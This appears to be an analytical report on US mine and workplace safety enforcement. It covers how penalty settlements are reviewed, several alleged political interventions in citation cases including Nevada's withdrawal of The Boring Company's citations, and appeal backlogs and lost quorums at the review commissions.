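Judges rarely refuse a settlement. They approved 99.8 percent of those proposed between fiscal year 2015 and the middle of fiscal year 2018. National Law Review counted only about 15 reported refusals over three years in the mid-1990s, even though that was the strictest period in 25 years. The high approval rate may mean that judges barely examine settlements, or that lawyers who know they must explain a deal don't propose indefensible ones. We can't tell which from the rate alone.

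#### Disputes over the finding

The next dispute was over settlements that did change the finding. Knight Hawk Coal had contested three citations at its Illinois mine, and the department agreed to cut the fines from $7,960 to $4,590 and remove two "significant and substantial" labels. One of those citations concerned the mine's roof control plan, and the inspector had apparently discovered the violation after part of the roof fell. The judge asked why that violation was unlikely to hurt anyone and got no satisfactory answer.

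The commission ruled four to one in 2024 that the department must justify removing the label. The majority worried about deals like Kraft's, in which an operator pays the full fine and gets a milder finding. Such a deal could be very valuable to the operator, because a pattern of significant and substantial violations can lead MSHA to close part of a mine. The dissenting commissioner, William Althen, argued that section 110(k) mentions only penalties and that the choice of label belongs to the prosecutor. His reading fits the word "penalty" more closely, but it would let the department drop the most damaging part of a citation in a settlement without review, as long as the fine stayed the same.

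In March 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the department's challenges without deciding who was right, because neither this case nor *Crimson Oak Grove* had reached a final order. The commission had not sent anyone to defend its rulings, and the mine operators agreed with the department, so the court had to appoint an outside lawyer to argue the commission's side.

That lawyer conceded that the Secretary could still dismiss any of the cases unconditionally. Section 110(k) therefore appears to restrict settlements but not unconditional dismissals. If an official wanted to help a favored mine, dropping the whole case could be easier than cutting the fine by a third, because only the cut would need a judge's approval.

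The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission has since gone further, in *Secretary of Labor v. Peabody Southeast Mining, LLC* (2026). An inspector had found coal heaped 32 inches high along 300 feet of a running conveyor belt. After a hearing, a judge found two "unwarrantable failures", meaning conduct worse than ordinary negligence. Peabody appealed, and then the company and the department jointly asked the commission to remove that label from both orders and reduce the fines, citing the uncertainty of the appeal. On August 17, 2026, the commission refused and upheld the judge's findings.

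### Crandall Canyon

The Crandall Canyon settlement shows how much can change even with a judge's approval. On August 6, 2007, a collapse at this Utah coal mine killed six miners, and ten days later another killed three people trying to rescue them. MSHA blamed a grossly deficient mine design. It charged the operators, Genwal Resources and its parent Andalex, with 20 violations and proposed $1,639,351 in penalties. Both companies belonged to Murray Energy.

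The civil case stopped from December 2008 to March 2012 while the Justice Department carried out a criminal investigation. Genwal pleaded guilty to two charges, and the criminal settlement carried a $500,000 fine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah mine operator to pay nearly $1M in fines*. The civil settlement followed in September 2012. Judge Richard Manning approved it one week after the Labor Department announced it, and the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Genwal Resources, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor* (2012) lists the result for each violation:

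| Outcome | Violations | Proposed | Final | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flagrant" label kept | 3 | $660,000 | $634,000 | 96% |
| "Flagrant" label removed | 1 | $220,000 | $60,000 | 27% |
| Vacated | 3 | $340,000 | $0 | 0% |
| All others | 13 | $419,351 | $255,351 | 61% |
| Total | 20 | $1,639,351 | $949,351 | 58% |

"Flagrant" is the most serious label in mine law and allows the highest fines. Two of the three flagrant violations that survived were directly related to the charges in Genwal's guilty plea, according to the US Department of Labor's *US Labor Department announces settlement in Crandall Canyon Mine collapse*. The plea probably helped protect them, because the company could hardly keep disputing facts it had admitted in criminal court. The four-year delay cost the public more than the table shows. At the 5 percent discount rate used earlier, the final payment was worth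 about 48 percent of the proposed penalty.

The operators admitted the violations only "for purposes of proceedings under the Mine Act". That wording let MSHA use the findings against them later but made the admission less useful to anyone else. The Labor Department's chief lawyer said the companies had acknowledged responsibility for the failures behind the tragedy. On the same day, Genwal denied that any of the violations had led to the collapse, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Utah Mine Operator Settles $949,000 in Fines for Fatal 2007 Collapse*. Murray Energy's chief had always blamed an earthquake for the collapse.

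The settlement also cut the fines for other Murray Energy mines in Utah by about 34 percent, from roughly $303,000 to $200,649, but did not change any of their citations. A year later, the engineering firm that had advised Genwal settled separately. Manning (2013), in *Agapito Associates, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor*, approved a cut in its fine from $220,000 to $100,000, removed the flagrant label and lowered the firm's negligence from "reckless disregard" to "high". The firm had a real defense, since it maintained that Genwal had ignored its recommendations.

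Nothing in the published decisions suggests political pressure. But Manning did not repeat the detailed reasons for the Genwal changes, which are in the parties' motion, so an outsider reading his decision can see which findings the department gave up but not why.

### What the agencies get in return

The Oscar Mayer case supports OSHA's argument that settlements get hazards fixed sooner. Workers there got repairs and extra training within months, while a contested case might have taken years. McCluskey and her colleagues reply that OSHA shouldn't lower fines in return for companies doing what the law already requires. They would allow reductions only for improvements beyond that, and they point out that the review commission can order such improvements itself.

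Mine cases suggest that agencies have reasons to lower fines besides getting hazards repaired quickly. The inspector at Peabody's mine ordered the belt shut down on the spot, and crews finished clearing it two days later, almost four years before the case ended. MSHA didn't need to offer a lower fine to get a quick repair. Yet the mine settlements described here still cut fines by 30 to 55 percent, at least as much as OSHA's typical cut in a fatality case. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that the risk and cost of a trial matter a great deal.

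Promises of better conduct are harder to judge. When OSHA returned to Allen Family Foods within a year of the 2009 inspection, it found nothing to cite. In 2014 and 2015 it found another nine serious violations at the same plant. It settled the second of those cases informally too, reclassifying one violation.

A larger case followed a 2006 fire that killed two miners at Massey Energy's Aracoma mine in West Virginia. The 2008 *Decision Approving Settlement* reduced $2,806,027 in fines to $1.7 million, and the operator promised to reduce its violations. Any special plan for reducing serious violations would end once a mine was no longer close to receiving a warning for a pattern of violations. In 2010 an explosion at another Massey mine, Upper Big Branch, killed 29 people. The promises covered other mines, so the explosion doesn't prove that Massey broke them, but they evidently did not make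 the whole company safe.

The shortage of lawyers is a better argument for settling. The Agapito case had already required extensive preparation and expert witnesses before a second judge helped the parties avoid a long trial. But avoiding a trial means accepting a lower fine. In the American Coal case, the department's worst possible outcome at trial was a 50 percent cut. If the only other possible outcome was a full win, a guaranteed 30 percent cut would have matched the expected result of a trial only if the worst outcome had a 60 percent chance (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7). If that chance was smaller, the savings in legal work and the value of the intact citations would have had to make up the difference.

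A shortage of lawyers is also a better reason to cut the fine than to rewrite the finding. American Coal's settlement would have spared the department a trial and still left all 32 citations available to use against the company later. But a company that expects to lose contracts over the word "willful" may reject such a deal, and the agency must then decide whether keeping the word is worth a trial.

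## Cases in which governors or presidents were said to have intervened

In a settlement, a company usually has to offer the agency something, and the agency follows its own procedures, even if loosely. In 2025, Nevada dropped three willful citations against The Boring Company without a settlement, an informal conference or an appeal, one day after the company's president called the governor's office. State officials say they were correcting a legal error. Similar disputes followed a death at an Amazon warehouse in Indiana, the federal government's treatment of meat plants during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a coal slurry spill in Kentucky in 2000.

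### Nevada and The Boring Company, 2025–26

The Boring Company, Elon Musk's tunneling business, is digging a network of tunnels under Las Vegas where Teslas carry passengers. Its crews use a chemical accelerant to harden the grout around the tunnel, and some of the accelerant ends up in the muck on the tunnel floor. On December 10, 2024, the muck burned the legs of two county firefighters during a rescue drill. They left the hospital the same day but have permanent scars. Nevada runs its own workplace safety plan, so Nevada OSHA handled the case.

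On May 28, 2025, Nevada OSHA gave the Boring Company three citations, all classed as both willful and serious, over protective clothing, training in its use, and information about the chemicals. The proposed fines totaled $425,595. In *Two firefighters suffered chemical burns in a Boring Co. tunnel*, a Fortune investigation, Mathews and Schwartz (2025) calculated that this would have been the agency's third-largest initial penalty since 2015. Its median initial penalty in the first half of 2025 was $5,142.

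Steve Davis, the company's president, called the governor's office the same day. He reached Chris Reilly, Governor Joe Lombardo's infrastructure coordinator, who had spent more than seven years at Tesla. Reilly contacted Kristopher Sanchez, whom Lombardo had appointed to head the department that oversees Nevada OSHA. The next morning Sanchez met the agency's managers and lawyers, and Nevada OSHA decided to withdraw the citations. At 4 p.m. Sanchez, Reilly and other officials met Davis and told him about the decision before he could begin his 25-page slide presentation. On June 6 the agency told the company that it would not issue new citations.

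Lombardo did not attend the meeting, according to the calendar that Mathews and Schwartz obtained, and the state's list of participants names Reilly but not Lombardo. The Nevada Independent's *Federal OSHA officials OK justification for dismissal of citations*, however, describes it as a meeting between Lombardo and Davis.

#### The accusation and the denial

One person who had worked on the case file told Mathews and Schwartz that the decision came from "above the agency". Jess Lankford, who ran Nevada OSHA until 2021, called the involvement of the governor's office "absolutely not appropriate". The company could have followed the normal route of objecting in writing and asking for an informal conference.

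State officials said in the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that the governor's office often passes on complaints from businesses, that nobody told Sanchez what to decide, and that Reilly would have supported keeping the citations if they had merit. They also said that the agency's lawyers first saw the citations on May 29, found them legally inadequate, and would have recommended withdrawing them regardless of who had complained.

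Victoria Carreón, who runs the division that oversees Nevada OSHA, told Mathews and Schwartz that the company's complaint to the governor's office led the lawyers to review the citations. The two sides therefore agree that the complaint caused the review, but they dispute whether it also affected the result.

#### The claimed legal defects

The division's lawyer, Ortiz (2025), gave the fullest legal explanation in *The Boring Company Citation Issues with Inspection No. 1799833*. Her memo is dated November 17, 2025, nearly six months after the withdrawal and five days after Fortune published its story.

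Some of the defects were real. The inspector had to explain separately for each violation what the company knew and why its conduct was willful, but pasted the same explanation into all three worksheets, so two of them discussed the wrong safety standard. The worksheets also contained evidence against a willful charge. The company had ordered chemical-resistant overalls, held six safety meetings with the fire department and approved the firefighters' own protective clothing at the department's request. Ortiz noted that even a mistaken attempt to control a hazard usually defeats a willful classification.

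The penalty calculation made little sense either. For the first violation, the inspector started at $141,865, applied a multiplier of ten, arrived at $165,514 and then went back to $141,865 without explanation. The inspector made another mistake, which favored the company, by rating the likely injury as only medium severity even though the burns left permanent scars.

The memo gives less support to the state's claim that no citation of any kind was possible. Nevada OSHA told Fortune (2025) that it could not consider a milder classification because three of the four elements of a violation were missing. The four elements are that the standard applied, the employer violated it, workers were exposed, and the employer knew. Ortiz did not say which three were missing. She argued that the evidence contradicted the clothing charge, but she also wrote that the worksheets "needed to be corrected"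 to support the individual charges and recommended withdrawal "pending further review". The inspector had also cited "previous related injuries" as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Ortiz quoted that passage but did not explain why those injuries mattered so little.

If Nevada applied the same six-month limit as federal OSHA, the agency had until about June 10 to issue corrected citations, only 12 days after it withdrew the old ones. An inspector hurrying to meet that deadline might well have skipped the legal review. But a supervisor who wanted to save the case could have used those 12 days to rewrite three worksheets.

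By a rough calculation, the legal defects could explain removing most of the fine. If the evidence supported three serious violations but not willful ones, and Nevada's cap per violation matched the federal $16,550, the company could have owed at most $49,650, or 12 percent of the original amount. Correcting the classification would therefore have justified removing at least $375,945. The remainder is small for a company that Mathews and Schwartz reported was worth $5.6 billion, but three serious findings would have stayed on its record. The full withdrawal reduced the surviving share S to zero and also removed the findings.

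#### The federal review

Federal OSHA had opened an inquiry by December 2025 after a complaint about Nevada's handling of the case. Mathews (2025) explained in *After citations against Elon Musk’s Boring Company were suddenly withdrawn* that in such reviews the regional office reads the case file and interviews state officials, usually finishing within 60 days.

OSHA (2026) found in a review published on February 12 that Nevada had "reasonable justification" to withdraw the willful citations, because the evidence did not show intentional disregard or plain indifference. The reviewers also confirmed that staff had altered the case file and removed documents from it, and that nobody had recorded a reason for the withdrawal. Nevada's manual explained how to withdraw a citation at an informal conference but did not specify what officials should document for withdrawals made outside one. The reviewers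 recommended clearer rules on when to consult lawyers, what to record and when staff may change a file.

State officials treated the result as vindication. In the Nevada Division of Industrial Relations' *Division of Industrial Relations statement on conclusion and findings* (2026), Sanchez said that it confirmed what the state's lawyers had identified. Barab, deputy head of federal OSHA under President Obama, objected that the reviewers had considered only whether the violations were willful, not whether Nevada should have kept them as serious ones, and that they had ignored political influence.

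Both objections are fair. The published letter does not mention the governor's office, Reilly or the call. Its legal conclusion supports a downgrade, but the state took a more drastic step. The reviewers may also have been in an awkward position, since Davis had just been helping Musk run the Department of Government Efficiency for the same federal administration. Nobody has produced evidence that this affected their work.

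#### The altered case file

The reporters learned about the missing diary entry only because an agency employee had given them an older copy of the file. That copy recorded a May 29 meeting with the company, the director's office and the governor's office, but the version the state released under public-records law in October 2025 omitted it. After the reporters asked about the difference, Nevada OSHA added an entry describing a "collaborative meeting" with the employer, but the entry did not mention the governor's office.

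Officials said they had not ordered the deletion and that a forensic check could not establish who changed the document or when. Sanchez told a legislative committee on February 3, 2026, that the state had not hired an outside investigator or filed a police report, and that he had no written account of the forensic method (Mathews, 2026, *Key Nevada legislator says lawmakers will push for independent audit*). The governor's office declined to attend. The company told the committee at 8:40 p.m. on the Sunday before the Tuesday hearing that it would not attend either, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Joint Interim Standing Committee on Growth and Infrastructure Draft Minutes* (2026).

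The federal reviewers found that Nevada OSHA staff had intentionally removed the signed citations and other documents "to align with the withdrawal", then rewritten the narrative to match. They called the differences between the diary versions minor. Confusion might explain why an employee removed citations that no longer applied, but not why anyone deleted the diary entry, since the meeting it recorded took place whether or not the citations were valid.

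The state's explanations have also shifted. In March 2026 Lombardo linked the lost records to a cyberattack on the state in August 2025. Solis (2026) reported in *Democrats renew call for probe of rescinded Boring fines* that by June his office had said he "simply conflated two issues" and that the real obstacle was a limit on how long the state keeps backups. Yet federal OSHA had said in February that it had recovered the original documents. Both statements could be true if the reviewers obtained copies from someone other than the governor's technology office.

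#### Calls for an independent inquiry

In March 2026, two Democratic legislators, Howard Watts and Rochelle Nguyen, asked the governor's office for an independent and public review of the altered record, with a written plan by April 17 (Mathews, 2026, *Nevada legislators press Governor Lombardo on Boring Co. oversight*). They noted that altering or concealing a public record can be a felony in Nevada. In late May, two other Democrats, Representative Dina Titus and Assemblymember Cinthia Moore, also demanded an independent investigation. The department's spokesperson called the accusation of a cover-up "political theater".

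Lombardo, a Republican, was running for re-election at the time, so his critics had a political motive. That motive is a reason to prefer an outside investigator to a legislative committee, but it does not explain the deleted entry. Lombardo lost in November to the Democrat Aaron Ford, according to CBS News' *Democrat Aaron Ford wins 2026 Nevada governor's race* (2026).

An ordinary employer with the same three citations could probably also have had the "willful" classification removed. It would have had to hire a lawyer, request a conference and wait, and it might well have ended up with three serious violations and a smaller fine. On the published evidence, access to the governor's office got The Boring Company a much faster review by more senior people, and possibly a better result. The evidence does not show that Lombardo or Reilly asked for that result.

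Mathews and Schwartz reported that Nevada OSHA has since introduced a mandatory 30-day legal review for cases involving "high-profile" or "large-scale" employers. The review should catch bad worksheets, but it also takes up a month of the time available to issue a citation and gives large companies a safeguard that a small roofing firm may not get.

### Indiana and Amazon, 2017–20

On September 24, 2017, Phillip Lee Terry, a maintenance worker at an Amazon warehouse in Plainfield, Indiana, died when part of a forklift fell on him while he was working underneath it. Indiana also has a state plan, and its agency issued four serious citations with $28,000 in fines, mainly because it found that Amazon had not trained Terry properly. Indiana was then competing with other states for Amazon's planned second headquarters, which the company said would bring up to 50,000 jobs.

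The inspector, John Stallone, secretly recorded a call between his director, Julie Alexander, and Amazon managers on November 20, 2017. Reveal, the news outlet of the Center for Investigative Reporting, made the recording public two years later. On the call, Alexander explained how Amazon might lower its fines and what it would need to blame the death on "employee misconduct". This recognized defense is demanding because the employer has to show that it had a suitable safety rule, taught it to workers, checked that they followed it and disciplined those who did not.

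Stallone said that a few days later the state's labor commissioner called him into a meeting with Governor Eric Holcomb. He said that Holcomb talked about how much the headquarters would mean to Indiana, and that the commissioner then told him to back off or resign. Stallone left the agency that December. Holcomb's office denied that the meeting took place. About a year after Terry's death, Indiana signed an agreement with Amazon that deleted all four citations and the fines, on the ground that the misconduct defense applied.

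Federal OSHA later concluded that Indiana had dropped the case too early. Indiana's withdrawal is therefore harder to defend than Nevada's because federal reviewers agreed that Nevada's agency could not prove its charge as written. An early withdrawal can still have an innocent cause, such as a shortage of lawyers or an overly lenient director.

The recording shows Alexander helping Amazon with its defense before the company had formally proved it. Officials do explain possible defenses to employers at informal conferences, so the call alone doesn't establish a political motive. The accusation against the governor depends on Stallone's memory of a meeting he did not record. It counts in his favor that he had direct knowledge and gave up his job, but he was also in dispute with the managers he accused.

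The $28,000 was trivial for Amazon, but the agreement also removed the official finding that the company's safety failures had exposed a worker to a fatal hazard.

### Meat plants, 2020

In spring 2020, Covid-19 spread quickly among workers who stood close together on meat-processing lines. Several large plants closed, and the companies warned of food shortages. On April 26, federal OSHA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published joint guidance on spacing, barriers, masks and screening.

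Two days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 13917, which gave the Secretary of Agriculture powers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry in an emergency. The order instructed the Secretary to ensure that meat and poultry processors kept operating consistently with the joint guidance. It did not cancel any fine or require OSHA to stop inspecting.

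On the same day, the Labor Department's chief lawyer, Kate O'Scannlain, and the acting head of OSHA, Loren Sweatt, said in a statement that OSHA would use its enforcement discretion in favor of employers at these plants that tried in good faith to follow the guidance. They said the department would also consider supporting such employers in court if workers sued over exposure to the virus. They added that state and local authorities should not read the guidance as a basis for closing a plant.

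In September 2020 OSHA announced its first fines for large meat plants:

| Company and plant | Reported effects | Proposed fine |
|---|---|---|
| Smithfield, Sioux Falls, South Dakota | At least 1,294 workers infected, four deaths | $13,494 |
| JBS, Greeley, Colorado | Hundreds of workers infected, six deaths | $15,615 |

Unions and former OSHA officials called these fines trivial and attributed them to the administration's wish to keep the plants open. The department answered that Smithfield's fine was the legal maximum, which was correct for a single serious violation. OSHA had no standard for airborne infections, so it had to rely on the OSH Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognized serious hazards. OSHA could have imposed a much larger fine, up to $134,937 that year, only if it had classified the violation as willful or repeated.

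Smithfield contested the citation, then settled in 2021 and paid the full proposed penalty of $13,494, so the surviving share S was 1. If politics weakened this penalty, it did so before OSHA proposed it, by affecting how many violations inspectors charged and how seriously they classified them. S does not reflect such effects because it is measured from the proposed penalty.

There is better evidence that the industry influenced the order itself. In 2022 the Democratic majority on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published company emails and a draft executive order that Tyson Foods' lawyers had helped to prepare. Industry representatives had given the draft to the Agriculture Department before Trump signed an order with the same general purpose. The industry's trade group accused the subcommittee of relying on hindsight and using data selectively.

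The emails show successful lobbying over the policy, but not that anyone in the White House discussed a particular fine. On April 16, before the order, OSHA had told its inspectors to consider the good-faith efforts of employers in any industry if the pandemic had disrupted their usual safety work. Leniency toward meat companies was therefore partly a general policy. The offer to support the companies in lawsuits went further, and it came from the department whose lawyers would have to defend any citation against them.

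### The Martin County coal slurry spill, 2000

On October 11, 2000, the bottom of a coal waste reservoir in Martin County, Kentucky, broke through into an abandoned part of an underground mine. About 300 million gallons of slurry, a mixture of water, coal particles and rock, poured through the mine into local streams. The spill was more than 25 times the volume of the Exxon Valdez oil spill, though nobody died. The operator, Martin County Coal, belonged to Massey, which also owned the Aracoma and Upper Big Branch mines.

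The reservoir had leaked into the mine once before, in 1994. MSHA's investigators wanted to know what the company had promised to do after that leak and what it had told the agency about the thickness of the rock between the reservoir and the mine. They also had to examine MSHA itself, which had approved the company's plan.

A new president took office in January 2001, partway through the team's work. The team's leader, Tony Oppegard, was a political appointee of the outgoing administration and lost his job. Jack Spadaro, a mining engineer on the team who also ran MSHA's training academy, said that the new leader told them to finish quickly and that managers narrowed the list of violations and the criticism of MSHA. Spadaro resigned from the team and refused to sign the report. MSHA's leaders denied protecting the company.

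MSHA eventually charged Martin County Coal with two violations and proposed $110,000 in penalties, the maximum at the time. An administrative law judge cancelled one violation and reduced the total to $5,600, or 5 percent of the proposed amount, and the mine commission then took up the case. The judge's reduction is not evidence of political influence, because he was independent of MSHA and ruled on the evidence the agency had brought. But pressure on the investigators could have weakened that evidence, and so affected his decision without anyone contacting him.

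The Labor Department's inspector general examined Spadaro's complaints and did not uphold his central charge. The office blacked out much of its published report, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The decision to replace Oppegard is also ambiguous evidence of political interference, since new administrations routinely replace political appointees. The accusation depends mainly on whether the original team had a sound legal basis for the additional violations it was considering.

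### What the cases can prove

In all four cases, officials became more lenient after a political event, but we would expect that order whether they were responding to political pressure or to a strong legal objection. A company with a strong legal objection has reason to call the governor, and so does a company with a weak objection and good connections.

A missing explanation is weak evidence of a political override, because an estimated 49 percent of the informal-settlement reductions in the 2010 audit had none. Even if overrides were never explained in writing, a missing explanation would be only about twice as likely after an override as after an ordinary settlement (1 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2). It would therefore raise a 10 percent probability of an override to only about 18 percent. Deletion of an accurate entry is stronger evidence, because honest officials have much less reason to delete one.

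These cases are also a biased sample. We know about the deleted diary entry because an employee leaked a copy, and about the Indiana call because an inspector recorded it. Spadaro spoke publicly, and a congressional committee obtained the meat companies' emails. Where nobody leaks or records anything, a successful intervention may look like an ordinary withdrawal. Reporters also rarely hear about the calls that governors' offices ignore or the citations that agencies keep despite a complaint. Estimating how often politicians intervene, and how often they succeed, therefore requires statistical studies rather than these four cases.

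Different records would have settled each dispute:

| Case | Main uncertainty | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Boring Company | Whether the lawyers would have dropped every charge without the call | Legal notes from the morning of May 29, and the results of other complaints passed on by the governor's office |
| Amazon | Whether Holcomb met Stallone, and whether Amazon proved its defense | Building entry logs and calendars for the alleged meeting, and the evidence Amazon submitted before the agreement |
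| Meat plants | Whether officials softened the charges | Inspectors' draft citations, with any changes by OSHA's leaders and the department's lawyers |
| Martin County | Whether managers removed valid violations | The original team's draft list, with a dated legal reason for each deletion |

Most of these are routine documents that agencies could keep without an elaborate new system, though the agencies would also need to stop the officials involved from altering them.

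The comparison with other complaints would be especially useful in Nevada. State officials say that such referrals are standard practice and that most concern specific cases, so the governor's office and the department should have plenty of examples. The state's account would be much more convincing if lawyers had also reviewed other companies' citations within a day and withdrawn those with similar defects. If most other companies were only told how to contest their citations, The Boring Company's treatment would be hard to explain without its connections.

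An intervention could also make inspectors more cautious, an effect that even complete records might not show. A Nevada OSHA employee told Mathews and Schwartz that colleagues investigating the company feared they would "get disciplined for doing their job". The department said that it had addressed "staff performance issues" after the case and had assured inspectors of its full support. If inspectors nevertheless become more cautious, they may issue a milder citation for the next violation, or none at all, and there will be no withdrawal to investigate.

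## Appeals, empty review commissions and unpaid fines

A company can escape much of a penalty's effect without persuading anyone to reduce it. It can appeal, which can delay the case for years if the review commission has too few members to decide it, and it can decline to pay once the order is final. The amount of the fine does not change during this time, so the surviving share S barely reflects the delay. The delay affects the finding more than the fine, because an agency usually cannot use a finding to raise later fines until it is final.

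### What an appeal puts on hold

Contesting an OSHA citation usually suspends both payment and the repair deadline, but contesting a mine citation suspends only payment. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Reducing the Growing Backlog of Contested Mine Safety Cases* (2010), Republican congressman Glenn Thompson and MSHA's head, Joseph Main, agreed that mine operators still had to fix the hazards they were disputing.

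| | OSHA citation | Mine citation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Waits for the final order | Waits for the final order |
| Repairs | Wait too, unless the company disputes only the fine | Go ahead |
| Higher fines for later violations | Wait for the final order | Wait for the final order |

The delay itself saves a mine operator little money. Contested cases that ended in 2009 took an average of 587 days from citation to resolution. Interest of 8 percent does not start until 30 days after the final order, so at the 5 percent discount rate used earlier, the delay saved the operator between 7 and 8 percent of the fine.

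The operator gains more from the delay's effect on its violation history. Mary Lu Jordan, who chaired the mine commission, told the committee that a violation does not count toward that history until it is final. If an inspector finds the same hazard again during those 587 days, MSHA has to calculate the new fine without counting the first violation. Under MSHA's points system, the maximum score for repeat violations can more than quadruple a fine.

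### The surge in mine appeals after 2006

After the Sago explosion and two other fatal accidents in 2006, Congress set minimum fines for some serious violations, and MSHA adopted its steeper points system the next year. GAO's prediction that higher fines would bring more appeals soon came true, as Main's figures show:

| Year | Violations cited | Proposed fines ($m) | Violations contested | Fines contested, by value |
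|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 128,000 | 24.9 | 6% | 29% |
| 2006 | 140,000 | 35.1 | 7% | 35% |
| 2007 | 145,000 | 74.5 | 15% | 54% |
| 2008 | 174,000 | 194.2 | 24% | 69% |
| 2009 | 175,000 | 141.2 | 27% | 66% |

Operators mostly contested the expensive citations, but this did not cancel out the increase in fines. By these figures, uncontested fines rose from about $17.7 million in 2005 to $48 million in 2009.

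The mine commission could not keep up as its caseload grew from between 1,300 and 1,500 in the early 2000s to about 16,000 by February 2010. Those 16,000 cases covered about 82,000 violations and $210 million in fines. The average judge had 746 cases, up from 176. Ten corporations and the companies they controlled accounted for 39 percent of the contested violations.

#### Why operators appealed

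The committee's Democratic chairman, George Miller, accused some operators of abusing the appeals process to avoid tougher sanctions. Thompson blamed MSHA, which in February 2008 had stopped holding most of its pre-fine conferences, so operators had to contest a citation formally before they could discuss it.

The timing gives each of them some support. The contest rate had already doubled in 2007, before MSHA changed its conferences, and it rose another nine percentage points in 2008.

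Main pointed out that MSHA and the commission cancelled only about 0.5 percent of citations a year, and that most disputes were about how serious or negligent a violation was. Those ratings largely determine the fine, so operators had good reason to appeal them. Cecil Roberts, president of the miners' union, complained that some operators contested 91 percent of their penalties and that MSHA habitually lowered fines when operators contested them. If he was right about the discounts, contesting nearly every penalty made financial sense.

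#### The sanction for a pattern of violations

The backlog also made it harder for MSHA to use its strongest sanction against repeat offenders. If a mine has a pattern of "significant and substantial" violations, MSHA must order miners out of any area where it finds another one. But the agency counted only final orders toward a pattern, so an operator could postpone the sanction by appealing. According to Miller, 48 mines with more than 6,000 miners would probably have faced tougher sanctions without the backlog. He also said mines had cut serious violations by 72 percent after MSHA warned them of a possible pattern. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since a mine gets the warning after an unusually bad period.

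The backlog was only one obstacle. MSHA had never successfully imposed the sanction on any mine in more than 30 years, according to the *Joint Report on Backlog Reduction* (2015) by the mine commission (FMSHRC) and the Department of Labor. For most of that time, there was no large backlog. MSHA revised its criteria in 2010, and a 2013 rule let it count violations still under appeal. Yet the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine* (2019) found that the agency had not issued a pattern notice since 2014.

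#### How the agencies cleared the backlog

Congress provided $22 million in July 2010, less than four months after the Upper Big Branch explosion. The Labor Department used its share to hire 89 temporary staff, 74 of them lawyers, and paired them with mining experts who had authority to approve settlements. The commission increased its number of judges from nine to 20. Lawyers bundled many cases against the same operator into "global" settlements.

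MSHA also brought back early conferences in 2012. By June 2015 it had discussed nearly 15,000 violations at these conferences, and operators did not later contest 54 percent of them. That supports Thompson's complaint, although some of those operators might not have contested the violations even without a conference.

The caseload fell from 18,190 in September 2010 to 6,278 four years later, but the average case still took 459 days, about twice as long as before the surge. Because judges issued more decisions, the commissioners received more appeals, and their pending cases rose from eight in 2009 to 69 in 2013.

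FMSHRC and the Department of Labor reported how many cases they closed and how quickly, but not how much of the original fines remained. Closing cases quickly probably meant giving up some of that money. American Coal, for example, received a flat 30 percent discount on fines for citations from 2010, when the department had thousands of other cases to clear.

### Empty seats at the review commissions

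The minimum number of commissioners needed to act, called a quorum, is two of three at OSHRC and three of five at the mine commission. The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them, so inaction by either can leave a commission unable to decide appeals.

| | OSHRC | Mine commission |
|---|---|---|
| No quorum since | April 2023 | End of August 2026 |
| Length of the gap by early December 2026 | About 3 years and 7 months | About 3 months |
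| Known caseload | "Dozens" of appeals in October 2025 | About 1,100 cases expected at the start of 2026, mostly before its judges |

In both commissions, judges can still hold hearings and approve settlements without a quorum. Only the cases that reach the commissioners get stuck.

#### OSHRC

OSHRC lost its quorum when Amanda Wood Laihow's term expired in April 2023, leaving Cynthia Attwood as its only member. The Congressional Record (2024) shows a senator asking colleagues that November to confirm Laihow again and a second nominee, Mark Eskenazi. Both nominees had strong bipartisan support in committee, but the request evidently failed, because Attwood was still the only member a month later. Her term ended in April 2025, and OSHRC then had no commissioners for about six months.

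The Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare in October 2025, and he took office on November 3, according to OSHRC (2025). He is the only member, so OSHRC still lacks a quorum. The Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations* (2026) lists a second nominee, Michael Doyle, for a committee session on November 18, 2026. If the Senate confirms him, OSHRC can decide cases again, though two members may deadlock.

The number of stuck cases is uncertain. Young and Joyce (2025), in *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, put it at "dozens", and it has probably grown since. When the Senate ended an earlier gap in January 2020, 23 cases were waiting, according to the National Law Review.

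A review commission with one member can hold up more penalties than an empty one, because a lone commissioner can call up a judge's decision for review but can't decide the case. With no commissioners, nobody can call up a decision, so new decisions become final after 30 days and the losing side can go to a federal appeals court.

In December 2024 two House Democrats, Bobby Scott and Alma Adams, asked Attwood to stop selecting cases until OSHRC had more members, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Democrats Raise Concern for OSHRC Backlog, Judge Vacancies* (2024). They worried about workers at the sites in those cases, where employers may not yet have to fix the hazards.

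Cases are still going up for review. OSHRC's *Latest News Information* (2026) lists one that went up on October 21, 2026, more than two years after an employee of Continental Electric Construction got a shock from a battery at an Illinois data center. A case against Heartland Builders, which the judge had criticized for taking no part in an appeal it had started, went up on October 15. Neither case has a date for a decision. A decision about a third company, Geo Home Renovations, became final that month, so its case is over unless the company goes to court.

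At a 5 percent discount rate, a fine delayed for all of OSHRC's gap would have lost about 16 percent of its value. Many companies get a larger reduction through an informal settlement. The suspended repair deadline and the lack of a final order matter more than the fine's lost value.

#### The mine commission

The mine commission reached the same position much faster. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired one of its four members, Moshe Marvit, without alleging any of the misconduct that the Mine Act requires for removal, according to Barab (2026). That left three members, two of whom, Jordan and Timothy Baker, had terms due to end in late August. The commission issued four decisions between August 17 and 19, including the Peabody ruling that refused to soften a finding. It has since posted a notice that it will resume reviewing cases when it has a quorum again, and FMSHRC (2026) lists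 no later decision.

New cases are unlikely to pile up at the mine commission as they have at OSHRC, because two commissioners must agree to review a judge's decision and only one remains. But appeals the commission had already accepted are stuck, and companies and miners have lost a level of review.

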